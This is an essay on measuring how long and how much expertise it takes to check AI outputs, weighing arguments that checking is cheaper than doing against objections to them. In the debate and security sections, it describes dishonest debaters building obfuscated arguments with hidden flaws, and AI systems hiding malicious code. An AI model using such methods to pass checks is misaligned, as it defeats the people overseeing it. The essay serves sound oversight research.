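# Measuring how long and how much expertise it takes to verify AI outputs

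## What it means to measure the cost of checking

People who use an AI system's work, such as code, a report or a mathematical proof, have to decide whether it is good enough to rely on. This is called verification, or checking, and its cost is the time and expertise it takes. AI systems now produce in minutes work that would take a skilled person days, but the people checking it read no faster than before. Software engineers, AI researchers and people who study scientific publishing have all measured parts of this cost, mostly in different units. Many of them also write as if a task is either "verifiable" or not.

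A small software repair shows what a measurement has to record. A data pipeline (a series of programs that run one after another) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, crashed because a folder did not exist. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave this repair and several others from the same code base to AI models, the code's maintainers and outside contractors. A maintainer fixed the missing folder in 5 minutes, and a contractor took 81. Graders then scored the solutions as they would a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is merged into the code base. A change that needed a fundamental rewrite got 0, and one that was ready to merge got 1.

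Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution, and their scores correlated at 88 to 91 percent. Contractors took 8 minutes, and their scores correlated at only 50 to 60 percent. The sample is small, and graders can agree on a wrong score. The AI models in the test are also long out of date, though that matters little for the human timings. Even so, we can't say how long it takes to check a repair without specifying who is checking and how sure they need to be.

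### A definition with three inputs

Let T(x, e, r) stand for the time that a checker of expertise e needs to judge output x at reliability r. In principle one could measure it like this. Give outputs of the same kind to many checkers of the same kind, stop each of them after t minutes, ask for a verdict, and count how many verdicts are right. T is the shortest time at which that share reaches r:

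T(x, e, r) = min { t : P(correct verdict | x, e, t) ≥ r }

If no amount of time is enough, T is infinite.

Expertise includes both general skill and knowledge of the specific material being checked. METR's contractors were competent engineers who didn't know this code base, and some had to ask "what is DVC?" about a tool the maintainers used routinely. Checking time also depends on the tools available. A reviewer can finish sooner with a good set of automated tests than without them, so a study has to hold the tools fixed or report them.

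A single percentage can mislead as a measure of reliability. If 95 of every 100 code changes are sound, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95 percent of the time, but spends no time checking and lets through every error. A useful statement of r therefore gives both the share of flawed outputs the checker rejects and the share of sound outputs the checker accepts.

People choose how high to set those rates, and they vary them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 software practitioners matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these practitioners, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for the AI-written ones. The share who said they would block approval while some doubt remained was 19.4 percent for human-written changes and 43.9 percent for AI-written ones. These figures are self-reported, but if reviewers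 do act this way, the same code takes more work to check once they believe an AI wrote it, because r is higher.

Even with r fixed, T varies across outputs and checkers, so the cost of checking is a distribution. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3 percent of AI-written pull requests were merged almost immediately, while others went through repeated rounds of review. An instant merge may mean an easy check or no check at all. An output's length is a poor predictor of where it will fall in the distribution. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and that a claim an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days. Their paper is a commentary without timings, but the METR figures also suggest this.

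The effort required also varies within a single check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) divides the checking of a scientific paper into finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. Some of this takes a skim and some takes deep study. Every new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work.

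### What the word "verifiable" leaves out

Much of the current use of the word "verifiable" goes back to Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. This definition makes sense for training, where a program usually does the checking, so who checks and for how long are already settled.

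Time and expertise matter again when a person does the checking. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly confirm is working. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but checking whether a stranger can read private messages requires a security engineer and possibly several days. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a score from 0 to 1 for how far a machine can check an output's correctness. The score is finer than the label, but it is still one number attached to the output, and it doesn't account for who does the checking or how long the checking takes.

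Some parts of a consultant's report can be checked quickly by anyone while others take time and expertise, so a single label for how hard the report is to check has to ignore one or the other. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a health-care report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. A reader who looks up the names finds real people and may stop there. Searching for the studies takes a few more minutes and no special training. Judging whether the report's advice would relieve a shortage of nurses and doctors takes much longer and requires someone who knows health systems. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar accusation a year later, over as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

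### What the clock records

Few studies measure T directly. Most record something near it, and the differences can be large enough to reverse a conclusion.

Active checking time is the minutes a checker spends working on the check. Turnaround time runs from submission to verdict, and most of it may be waiting. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes three measures that engineers at Meta use: the time reviewers spend on the review page; the time a change spends in review, including waiting; and the time from publication to closure, which also includes the author's reworking. In a randomised trial in late 2024, Meta showed reviewers AI-written fixes alongside the code. Reviewers' active time rose by 6.7 percent and time in review by 5.5 percent, because they were also checking the AI's suggestions. The time from publication to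 closure rose by 3.0 percent, which was not statistically significant. A company that tracked only this last measure could have concluded that checking the suggestions added no time.

That last clock also mixes checking with repairing, which are separate jobs and often done by different people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) splits the life of a pull request into coding, waiting for a first human review, and the time from that review to merging or closing. Most of the extra time for AI-written changes came in the final stage, which took about 15 percent longer than for comparable human-written changes. But that stage includes rewriting and further waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily work 15 percent longer. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of tutor-checked AI study materials, recommends that course teams log both the checking time and the changes made to each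 item, which would at least allow someone to separate checking from repairing later.

The time people spend checking can also differ from the time they need. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave people 5 minutes to answer each multiple-choice question about short stories that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Unaided, they got 48.6 percent right, against a published figure of 93.5 percent for people working without that limit. Measuring the time spent would have given five minutes per question, which is almost no help in estimating the time needed to answer with 90 percent reliability. Reviewers under deadline are in a similar position, though nobody has openly set their limit. Difficulty can also affect the verdict instead of the time spent. In an experiment with 385 developers that Rahman and colleagues summarise,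 greater code complexity made people more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

Checkers can be confident in a wrong verdict, so their confidence can't stand in for correctness. In another part of the same experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave people specialised exam questions with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised their accuracy from 57 to 75 percent and their average confidence from 54 to 80 percent. On 84 of the 100 questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right, which leaves about sixteen wrong. If the group had been checking AI outputs, these would have been escaped errors, and asking the checkers how sure they felt would not have revealed them.

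When the checker is an AI system, money is a more natural unit than minutes. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built from AI-written misinformation, found that an article from the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents to generate and over 20 cents to fact-check with an AI agent. Paid web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the average cost of checking. The price should be reported with the agent's reliability, since a cheap agent may miss most of the falsehoods.

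### Median, percentile and tail

Two hypothetical queues each hold ten outputs. In queue A, every check takes 30 minutes. In queue B, the checks take 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 30, 40, 60, 120 and 480 minutes.

| | Queue A | Queue B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 min | 30 min |
| 90th percentile | 30 min | 120 min |
| Mean | 30 min | 83 min |
| Total | 5 h | 13 h 50 min |

The median is the middle value in the sorted list of checking times, so half the checks take no longer than that. The two queues have the same median, but queue B takes nearly three times as many hours in total. Other percentiles work the same way. If the 90th percentile is 120 minutes, nine in ten checks finish within two hours. The tail is the group of longest checks at the end of the list. In queue B, a single eight-hour check accounts for 58 percent of the total time.

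Which summary to use depends on the question. Meta (2022) tracked the 75th percentile of its review times and found that longer times at that percentile correlated with engineer dissatisfaction, so it is a reasonable measure for a company asking what makes review feel slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses the geometric mean of human working times, an average that gives very long times less weight, because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary mean. For queue B the geometric mean is about 40 minutes, and a manager who planned by multiplying it by ten would set aside less than half the hours the queue takes.

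### Abandoned checks

Some checks never reach a verdict. If a reviewer gives up after an hour, we know only that finishing would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Deleting it because it has no finishing time would discard the information that the check needed more than an hour.

Suppose the reviewer facing the eight-hour check in queue B gives up after an hour, and an analyst drops the case. The median of the remaining nine is still 30 minutes, but the mean falls from 83 minutes to 39, and the total from 13 hours 50 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The queue now looks quick to check because its longest case is missing from the data. A better method records the case as "longer than 60 minutes", as medical researchers do with survival times for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Even this method tends to underestimate checking time, because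 the standard techniques assume that reviewers who quit had about as much work left as those who carried on, when in fact reviewers are more likely to quit when a check is going badly.

When METR timed people working on its tasks, it kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Its payment scheme gave contractors a reason to give up early and move on to better-paid work. METR acknowledges that keeping only the successes biases the times short, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The same bias applies when timing people who check work, if only their successful attempts are kept.

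*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that 5.5 percent of AI-written bug fixes that projects closed without merging had a review that began but never reached a conclusion. These are the clearest censored cases. Another 4.6 percent got no reviewer, though the AI agent had asked for one. In a broader sample of 600 rejected AI-written pull requests, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, counted 228, or 38 percent, that closed without meaningful human attention. A check that nobody started gives no information about how long it would have taken, though it may indicate how scarce reviewers are. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 117 of 353 rejections and suggests treating such cases separately or leaving them out. Leaving them out is fair when grading the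 AI agents, but when estimating checking time it risks discarding the slowest checks.

### Why oversight depends on the distribution

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not reliably judge unaided. Some proposals have one AI system criticise another's output, or have two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Researchers test such methods partly by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then score how well they did. Each method is meant to lower T for the available checkers, or to make it finite where it was infinite, without lowering r. Lowering the median T may do little for safety if the dangerous errors are in outputs that take days to check, or that no available person can check at all. Checkers' hours are also limited, and the few outputs that take longest to check can use up most of them.

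People disagree about whether checking can keep up with AI. Some argue that checking work is so much easier than doing it that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Critics reply that this advantage is unreliable and often missing where it is most needed. Others think the limit is the number of hours skilled people have available, however long a single check takes. The disagreement depends on several things that people have begun to measure: how checking time compares with working time, what longer checks find, how much checking times vary, how far assistance can replace expertise, and what happens when an output has been shaped to pass the check.

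## The case that checking is much cheaper than doing

The best-known defender of this view is Jan Leike, who led alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Leike wants AI systems to take over most of that research while people evaluate the results. His plan saves little time unless results are much quicker to check than to produce.

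### Evaluation and generation

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, writes that "evaluation is easier than generation" and calls this "a very general property that holds across many domains". Spectators can tell who is winning a football match that few of them could play in. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike reasons that promotions and firings would be close to random if these judgements were uninformative.

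The examples are not equally strong. Football has a scoreboard, so the check is easy by design. Employers get some signal, but Leike doesn't claim it is reliable. He also lists exceptions. Most buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label promises, because that takes laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market. Writing your own signature is also easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours.

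Leike's most detailed example is academic research. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviewers spend about three hours each on it. Reviewing a paper therefore takes about 1.2 percent as long as writing it. When the conference compared separate committees' decisions, they agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 percent of the time on accepting the most highly rated papers.

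The 77 percent is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees can also agree on a paper whose results are wrong, since reviewers don't usually rerun the experiments. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk, Leike extended the claim that checking is easier than doing to alignment research. He said that if good alignment ideas were no easier to evaluate than to produce, whoever had one would struggle to convince others, who would have to wait until they had the same idea themselves. Researchers do persuade each other, so the argument has some force. But they also persuade each other of false things, and a human colleague is usually not trying to hide flaws from them.

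*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) applies the argument to AI researchers of roughly human ability, whose work people can read and understand because it is in their own field. Leike says that aligning systems far beyond that level is an unsolved problem. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear standard of success, although his team spent much of 2025 on them. Progress has been faster where a program can score the work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods against failures such as deception that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Benchmarks made those methods easy to compare, so the result doesn't show how long it takes to check a proposal that no benchmark can score.

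### The analogy with NP

Leike also draws on computer science. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and finding them by hand means trying one divisor after another. Anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Trying every divisor of a 20-digit number can take ten billion divisions, while multiplying two ten-digit factors takes about a hundred single-digit multiplications. Better methods exist, but factoring a large enough number is still so hard that internet security depends on that difficulty, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*.

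NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, such as a pair of factors, that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. If they are right, there are problems that no program can always solve quickly, even though a program given the certificate can always confirm a correct "yes" quickly.

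However, the quick check works in only one direction. An input that makes a program fail is a certificate that the program has a bug, but usually nothing so short proves that a program has none. John Wentworth objects in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* that the intuition behind this view comes from thinking about problems that are in NP to begin with. Anyone who applies the analogy to code or research therefore has to say what the certificate would be.

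### Where the gap is wide

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, claims more narrowly that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is far easier than producing it, even when nobody has stated a formal theorem. For example, people in these fields can recognise a good definition far more easily than they can come up with one. He thinks the gap is small in some other fields because everything rests on complicated judgements. He places alignment research in between, with some parts much easier to evaluate than others.

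Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, but that other kinds may be especially hard to evaluate. Leike is less hopeful about philosophy, where he doubts that evaluating work is always easier than doing it.

Christiano's claim also depends on how long the checker spends. He thinks fooling the checker is easier than doing good work when the check is short, but he expects good work to soon become the easier way to pass a long check in which well-informed critics point out holes. Such a check might take days, which would still be short compared with months of research.

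Wei sorts individual tasks in much the same way in the essay on verifier's law. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Recommending a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading a program for errors is tedious, but with a good set of test cases a computer can check any number of solutions. Suppose the tests take ten hours to write and one minute to run. Checking a single solution then takes ten hours and one minute, but checking a thousand takes an average of 1.6 minutes each. Preparation is therefore worthwhile when training an AI system, which makes many attempts at the same problem, but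 it helps much less when someone has to check a consultant's report once.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), makes a similar prediction with three conditions: the system can start the task afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. If they are right, AI will improve fastest on the work that is easiest to check, which would help the people who check it. But the skills a system learns from that work may also make it better at work that has no automatic score.

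### Why a check can be shorter than the work

A checker can often split an output into parts. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview, Leike described how OpenAI had used human feedback on every step of a mathematical solution, rather than only on the final answer as was usual. Judging one step takes less skill than judging the whole, but occasional mistakes add up over many steps. If a checker wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, a sound argument of 100 steps passes without objection only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone has to recheck each false alarm, but each one concerns only a single step.

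Rejecting bad work can be quicker still, because one serious flaw is enough. A reviewer who finds that the central calculation is wrong can stop reading. If an output has five serious flaws, and a brief look has an independent 30 percent chance of catching each, the reviewer will catch at least one 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30 percent if there is only one flaw. Careless work is therefore quick to reject, and reviewers spend most of their checking time on work that is sound or nearly so.

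The checker can also refuse anything that is too hard to judge. Christiano's example is a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile is barely over six inches would take precise instruments, but the person who asked for it can ask for a taller one. Someone who wants a program that eventually stops can likewise reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. The checker can also demand evidence along with the work, and the clearest kind is a formal proof that a proof assistant can check.

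Leike's 2022 essay applies this to an AI system whose code works only if a certain number is prime. If the system can't provide evidence that the number is prime, the checker rejects the code, even though it may be fine. A strict checker will reject a lot of sound work this way, and Leike accepts that the loss could be substantial.

That is tolerable while new attempts are cheap. Cook argues that people can tolerate unreliable AI solutions if verifying them is far easier than generating them. Suppose a check takes 5 percent of the time a person would need to do the work. If one output in ten passes, each accepted output requires ten checks on average, which take half as long as doing the work. If only one in twenty passes, checking takes as long as doing the work.

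### Using AI to help with the check

Leike expects people to need AI help with some of this checking. A large code base can contain more subtle bugs than a human reviewer would ever find, but a second AI system can point to a suspicious line and give an input that makes it fail. The reviewer then only has to confirm the bug. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, Leike added that finding bugs is easier to supervise than writing the code base, so people can give the feedback needed to train the second system.

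In a 2023 talk, Leike extends this idea to a series of levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks on their own. They can evaluate level-two tasks with the help of an assistant trained on level-one tasks, and level-three tasks with an assistant trained on level-two tasks. Leike calls this recursive reward modelling. In alignment research, level two would cover proposals whose flaws people could confirm once an assistant had pointed them out.

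This depends on the assistant pointing out the flaws that matter. A reviewer who has confirmed ten reported bugs still doesn't know whether the assistant missed others. From level three upwards, people also can't directly evaluate the assistant's own work, and Leike describes knowing when to trust it as one of the core difficulties.

Early tests gave mixed results. OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws in summaries. It later gave people a critic model to help them spot faulty code without running it. Their average accuracy rose, but by so little that it could have been noise, and Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered the result inconclusive.

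In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a smaller AI system could check, using grade-school mathematics problems. As training went on, people judged the solutions more accurately and in less time. However, they had only 45 seconds for each solution, and the model solved fewer problems than it could have.

### What the view predicts

Leike and Christiano don't state their claims in minutes, but the claims have measurable consequences. Let W be the time a skilled person needs to do a piece of work, and T the time needed to check it at a stated reliability. The checking fraction is T/W. If checking is much easier than doing, this fraction should be far below 1 for most tasks. Leike's estimate for NeurIPS papers gives a fraction of about 0.012, although the reliability of that checking is unknown.

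The fraction should also shrink as tasks get longer, because people on long projects spend much of their time on dead ends, and a checker only has to examine the final result. One model is that T grows in proportion to Wᵇ, where b is less than 1. If b is 0.5, a task that takes 100 times as long to do takes only 10 times as long to check, so the fraction falls to a tenth of what it was.

Benchmarks could make this prediction look better than it is. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) argues that long software projects contain more work that is hard to evaluate, and that benchmarks tend to leave such work out for that reason. A study that timed checking only on benchmark tasks would then miss many of the slowest checks.

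Assistance should also bring non-experts most of the way to expert reliability. If non-experts alone judge 60 percent of outputs correctly, experts 90 percent, and non-experts with an assistant 84 percent, the assistant has closed 80 percent of the gap.

Leike recommends an experiment that can measure how much AI assistance helps checkers, even when no expert is available to score the answers. Researchers take a real output and make a copy with a deliberate flaw. They show each checker one version at random, with or without an AI assistant. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can measure how often checkers find the flaw and how long it takes them. The main difficulty is making the planted flaws resemble the ones AI systems produce.

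The view would be weaker if checking ordinary professional work took nearly as long as doing it, or if the ratio of checking time to doing time stayed level or rose as tasks got longer. It would also be weaker if AI assistance made non-experts more confident but not much more accurate. Leike himself suggests that if NeurIPS reviewers had agreed no more often than chance, this would have been evidence against automating alignment research.

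Leike also describes a case in which the fraction might exceed 1. If an AI system may have hidden malicious code in a program, nobody can safely run it to see what it does. He writes that rewriting the whole program from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

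## The case that checking is not reliably cheaper

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, starts his objection with the analogy to NP. He also thinks the everyday examples of easy checking are a biased sample, because people tend to pay others for work whose quality they can judge, and so they see that kind of delegated work most often.

### Programs that halt

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI for tasks that have no exact check, still uses that analogy. It argues that anyone who can check solutions can also produce them by trying candidates until one passes, so the gap between checking and producing is the effort the search takes.

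Wentworth replies that NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the analogy shows at most that checking is easier than solving for problems in that class. It is not evidence about work outside it.

His counterexample is a request for a program that halts, or eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. Verifying that someone else's program halts can be much harder. For example, a program could test the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is false, so checking whether it halts means settling the conjecture.

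No procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. If a procedure H could, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about D either way. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that hasn't stopped may only be slow, and no general method can calculate how long to wait.

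People who think checking is easy reply that overseers only have to judge the particular outputs they receive, and can send back anything unclear, as Christiano suggested with the pile of sand. This answers the point about uncomputability, since Turing's result rules out a method that works for all programs but leaves open how hard any one program is to check.

But a programmer can easily write a program that is hard to check. Suppose the programmer picks a secret phrase of 20 letters and computes its fingerprint with a standard cryptographic function. The programmer then writes a program that tries every 20-letter phrase, halts if one has that fingerprint, and otherwise loops for ever. The programmer knows it halts, but anyone else may have to try up to 2 × 10²⁸ phrases, which would take about 600 billion years at a billion a second. If the programmer reveals the phrase, anyone can check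 in a moment that the program halts. The defenders' reply therefore works when short evidence exists and the programmer can supply it.

Some properties may have no evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. A program is secure only if no input lets an attacker in, so a reviewer has to account for every input. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. Reviewers can reason about the code instead, but the author has an advantage because they can stick to techniques they understand, while reviewers have to follow whatever techniques the author used.

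Christiano accepts that security holes are hard to find but, like Leike with bugs, expects AI systems to find them and people to confirm them. There is some evidence that people can confirm what AI systems find. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI tool flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 (83 percent).

AI reviewers still miss some errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Planted errors may differ from real ones, and Litvak didn't count false alarms. Still, the result fits Wentworth's complaint that when he uses AI to review research, he can't confirm a report that nothing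 is missing.

### Flaws that buyers don't notice

In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, Wentworth writes that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would expect to find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers choose between products on the features they notice. A manufacturer that improves anything else spends money and gains no sales, so the other flaws remain. Wentworth expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar flaws, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

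One of his examples is a sore neck. The chair, desk and screen put his head at an awkward angle, but he adjusts without noticing, and the pain comes hours later. Even then it takes some investigation to find the cause.

Some readers objected that it is still far easier to check that a chair is comfortable than to build one. They are right, and the example doesn't show a checking fraction, T/W, above 1. Wentworth answers that the properties people can easily check usually don't include all the ones that matter to them. A buyer can check whether a chair is comfortable for a minute by sitting in it for a minute, but checking whether it is comfortable for a year of desk work has a much longer T.

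In another of his examples, T does come close to W. A contractor delivers a large piece of code, and the client wants to know whether it does what it should and has no security holes. Software can verify the code against a formal specification, but someone has to write that specification first, which Wentworth thinks takes at least as much work as writing the code.

Learning what to look for can also take more effort than the work itself. One critic of Leike's plan guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good encryption system. Christiano still thinks that recognising a good system is easier than inventing one. Both claims can be true, because the effort of learning is spread across all the systems people check afterwards. It adds more to the work of checking in a young field, where people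 have done less of this learning.

In 2022 Wentworth tested a portable air conditioner himself. A model with a single hose blows room air outdoors, which draws warm air in to replace it. A second hose avoids this and costs about $20, on a machine that sells for $300 to $500. Wentworth predicted that adding one would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least 50 percent. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports an increase of 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent on high.

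Wentworth then noticed that the room stayed 13°F (7°C) cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off. Against that baseline, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling on the high setting, from 2.6°F to 5.1°F. He warns readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it. Critics added that the single-hose machine had kept the room comfortable, and that two-hose models are available to buy. Buyers may prefer the cheaper machine. The test is weak evidence that hidden flaws are common, but it is better evidence that checking is error-prone, since Wentworth knew what flaw he was looking for, had a dozen thermometers, and still chose a measure that didn't capture it.

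### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Wentworth also imagines a company of 100 workers whose product works only if they all do their parts correctly. When the product fails, the worker who built one connector still can't tell whether the fault was theirs, and finding out would be a large and expensive project.

Long arguments can fail in the same way. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the problem after tests of debate as an oversight method, with people playing the AI systems. Two debaters defended opposite answers to a question, usually one in physics, and broke the dispute into smaller claims until one was simple enough for the judge to decide. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. This was contrary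 to the hope that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. To support the answer they have to defend, they pick a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and implies their answer, then support that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but nobody has worked out which.

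Barnes and Christiano give a simplified illustration from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. But anyone who could always tell which one is false could find the factors, and that is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might see through this trick, but they couldn't find a reliable way to tell the obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones.

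Suppose an argument has 200 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. A checker who is 99.5 percent sure of each step, with independent doubts, should be only 37 percent sure of the conclusion (0.995²⁰⁰). Suppose also that the checker can settle any step with certainty in ten minutes, and thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound or has exactly one faulty step. Checking 20 random steps takes 3 hours 20 minutes and has a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, if there is one. If all 20 are fine, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50 to 47 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a fault if there is one, the checker must check 180 steps, which takes 30 hours.

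Something similar has happened in mathematics without anyone trying to deceive. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published a paper indicating that a result by Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was wrong, but he couldn't show where their proof failed. Voevodsky spent years checking the details and stayed convinced that the result was right. Nautilus reports that he confirmed only in 2013 that the main theorem was false. Mathematicians on the Category Theory Zulip, a discussion server, later shared a paper that identified a mistake in the proof. The 15 years are turnaround time, and nobody recorded how many hours of checking they included.

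Newer forms of debate avoid part of the problem by requiring arguments that still hold if they contain a few errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the sound papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. A checker who picks ten of the 66 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could overturn it, and the checker may have to read all 50.

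Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, a debater who relies on such a fragile argument loses, even if the argument is correct. An earlier method, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), has a similar restriction. The paper's main theorem was wrong in the first version, and three of the team later found and fixed the error. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgement only to answer questions can do substantially better. If Barnes and Christiano are right, many important decisions rest on arguments too long and fragile to check this way.

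### Research that nobody can test

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they can watch a number, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary science they judge experiments and interpretations, which is harder, but they have two strong tools: empirical feedback, which exposes wrong ideas when their predictions fail, and formal methods, such as checking the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating work with these tools. He calls research conceptual when neither tool helps much, and gives philosophy and futurism as examples.

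Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, without ever getting to see the answer. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, however hard the thinking behind it was, because people could check its mathematics and its predictions. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on how AI systems might become dangerous and on strategies that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith considers people's record of evaluating conceptual research weak, because their disagreements persist for so long. Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to use any one expert's verdict as ground truth.

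Wentworth replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both numbers, but he thinks the shorter one is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Carlsmith answered that a further experiment could probably settle this once someone had suggested it. That is true, but someone would first have to doubt a result that replicates.

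Even experts can misjudge an idea before anyone tries it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which the apparent quality of AI research ideas fell more than that of human ideas once researchers carried them out. In conceptual research, there may never be a trial that corrects such misjudgments.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about judging whether an AI system is safe to deploy. Testing this directly could mean deploying a dangerous system, so people have to combine indirect evidence. Suppose five tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous systems. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss about one dangerous system in 3,000. If the tests share a faulty assumption and miss the same systems, they miss one in five. The conclusion could then be badly wrong even if every test report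 is accurate. The researchers also expect AI systems to make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks AI systems could first do large amounts of empirical alignment research, including experiments on better ways to evaluate conceptual work. He also doubts that building an AI system that matches the best human experts at alignment research requires major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

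### Evidence for and against

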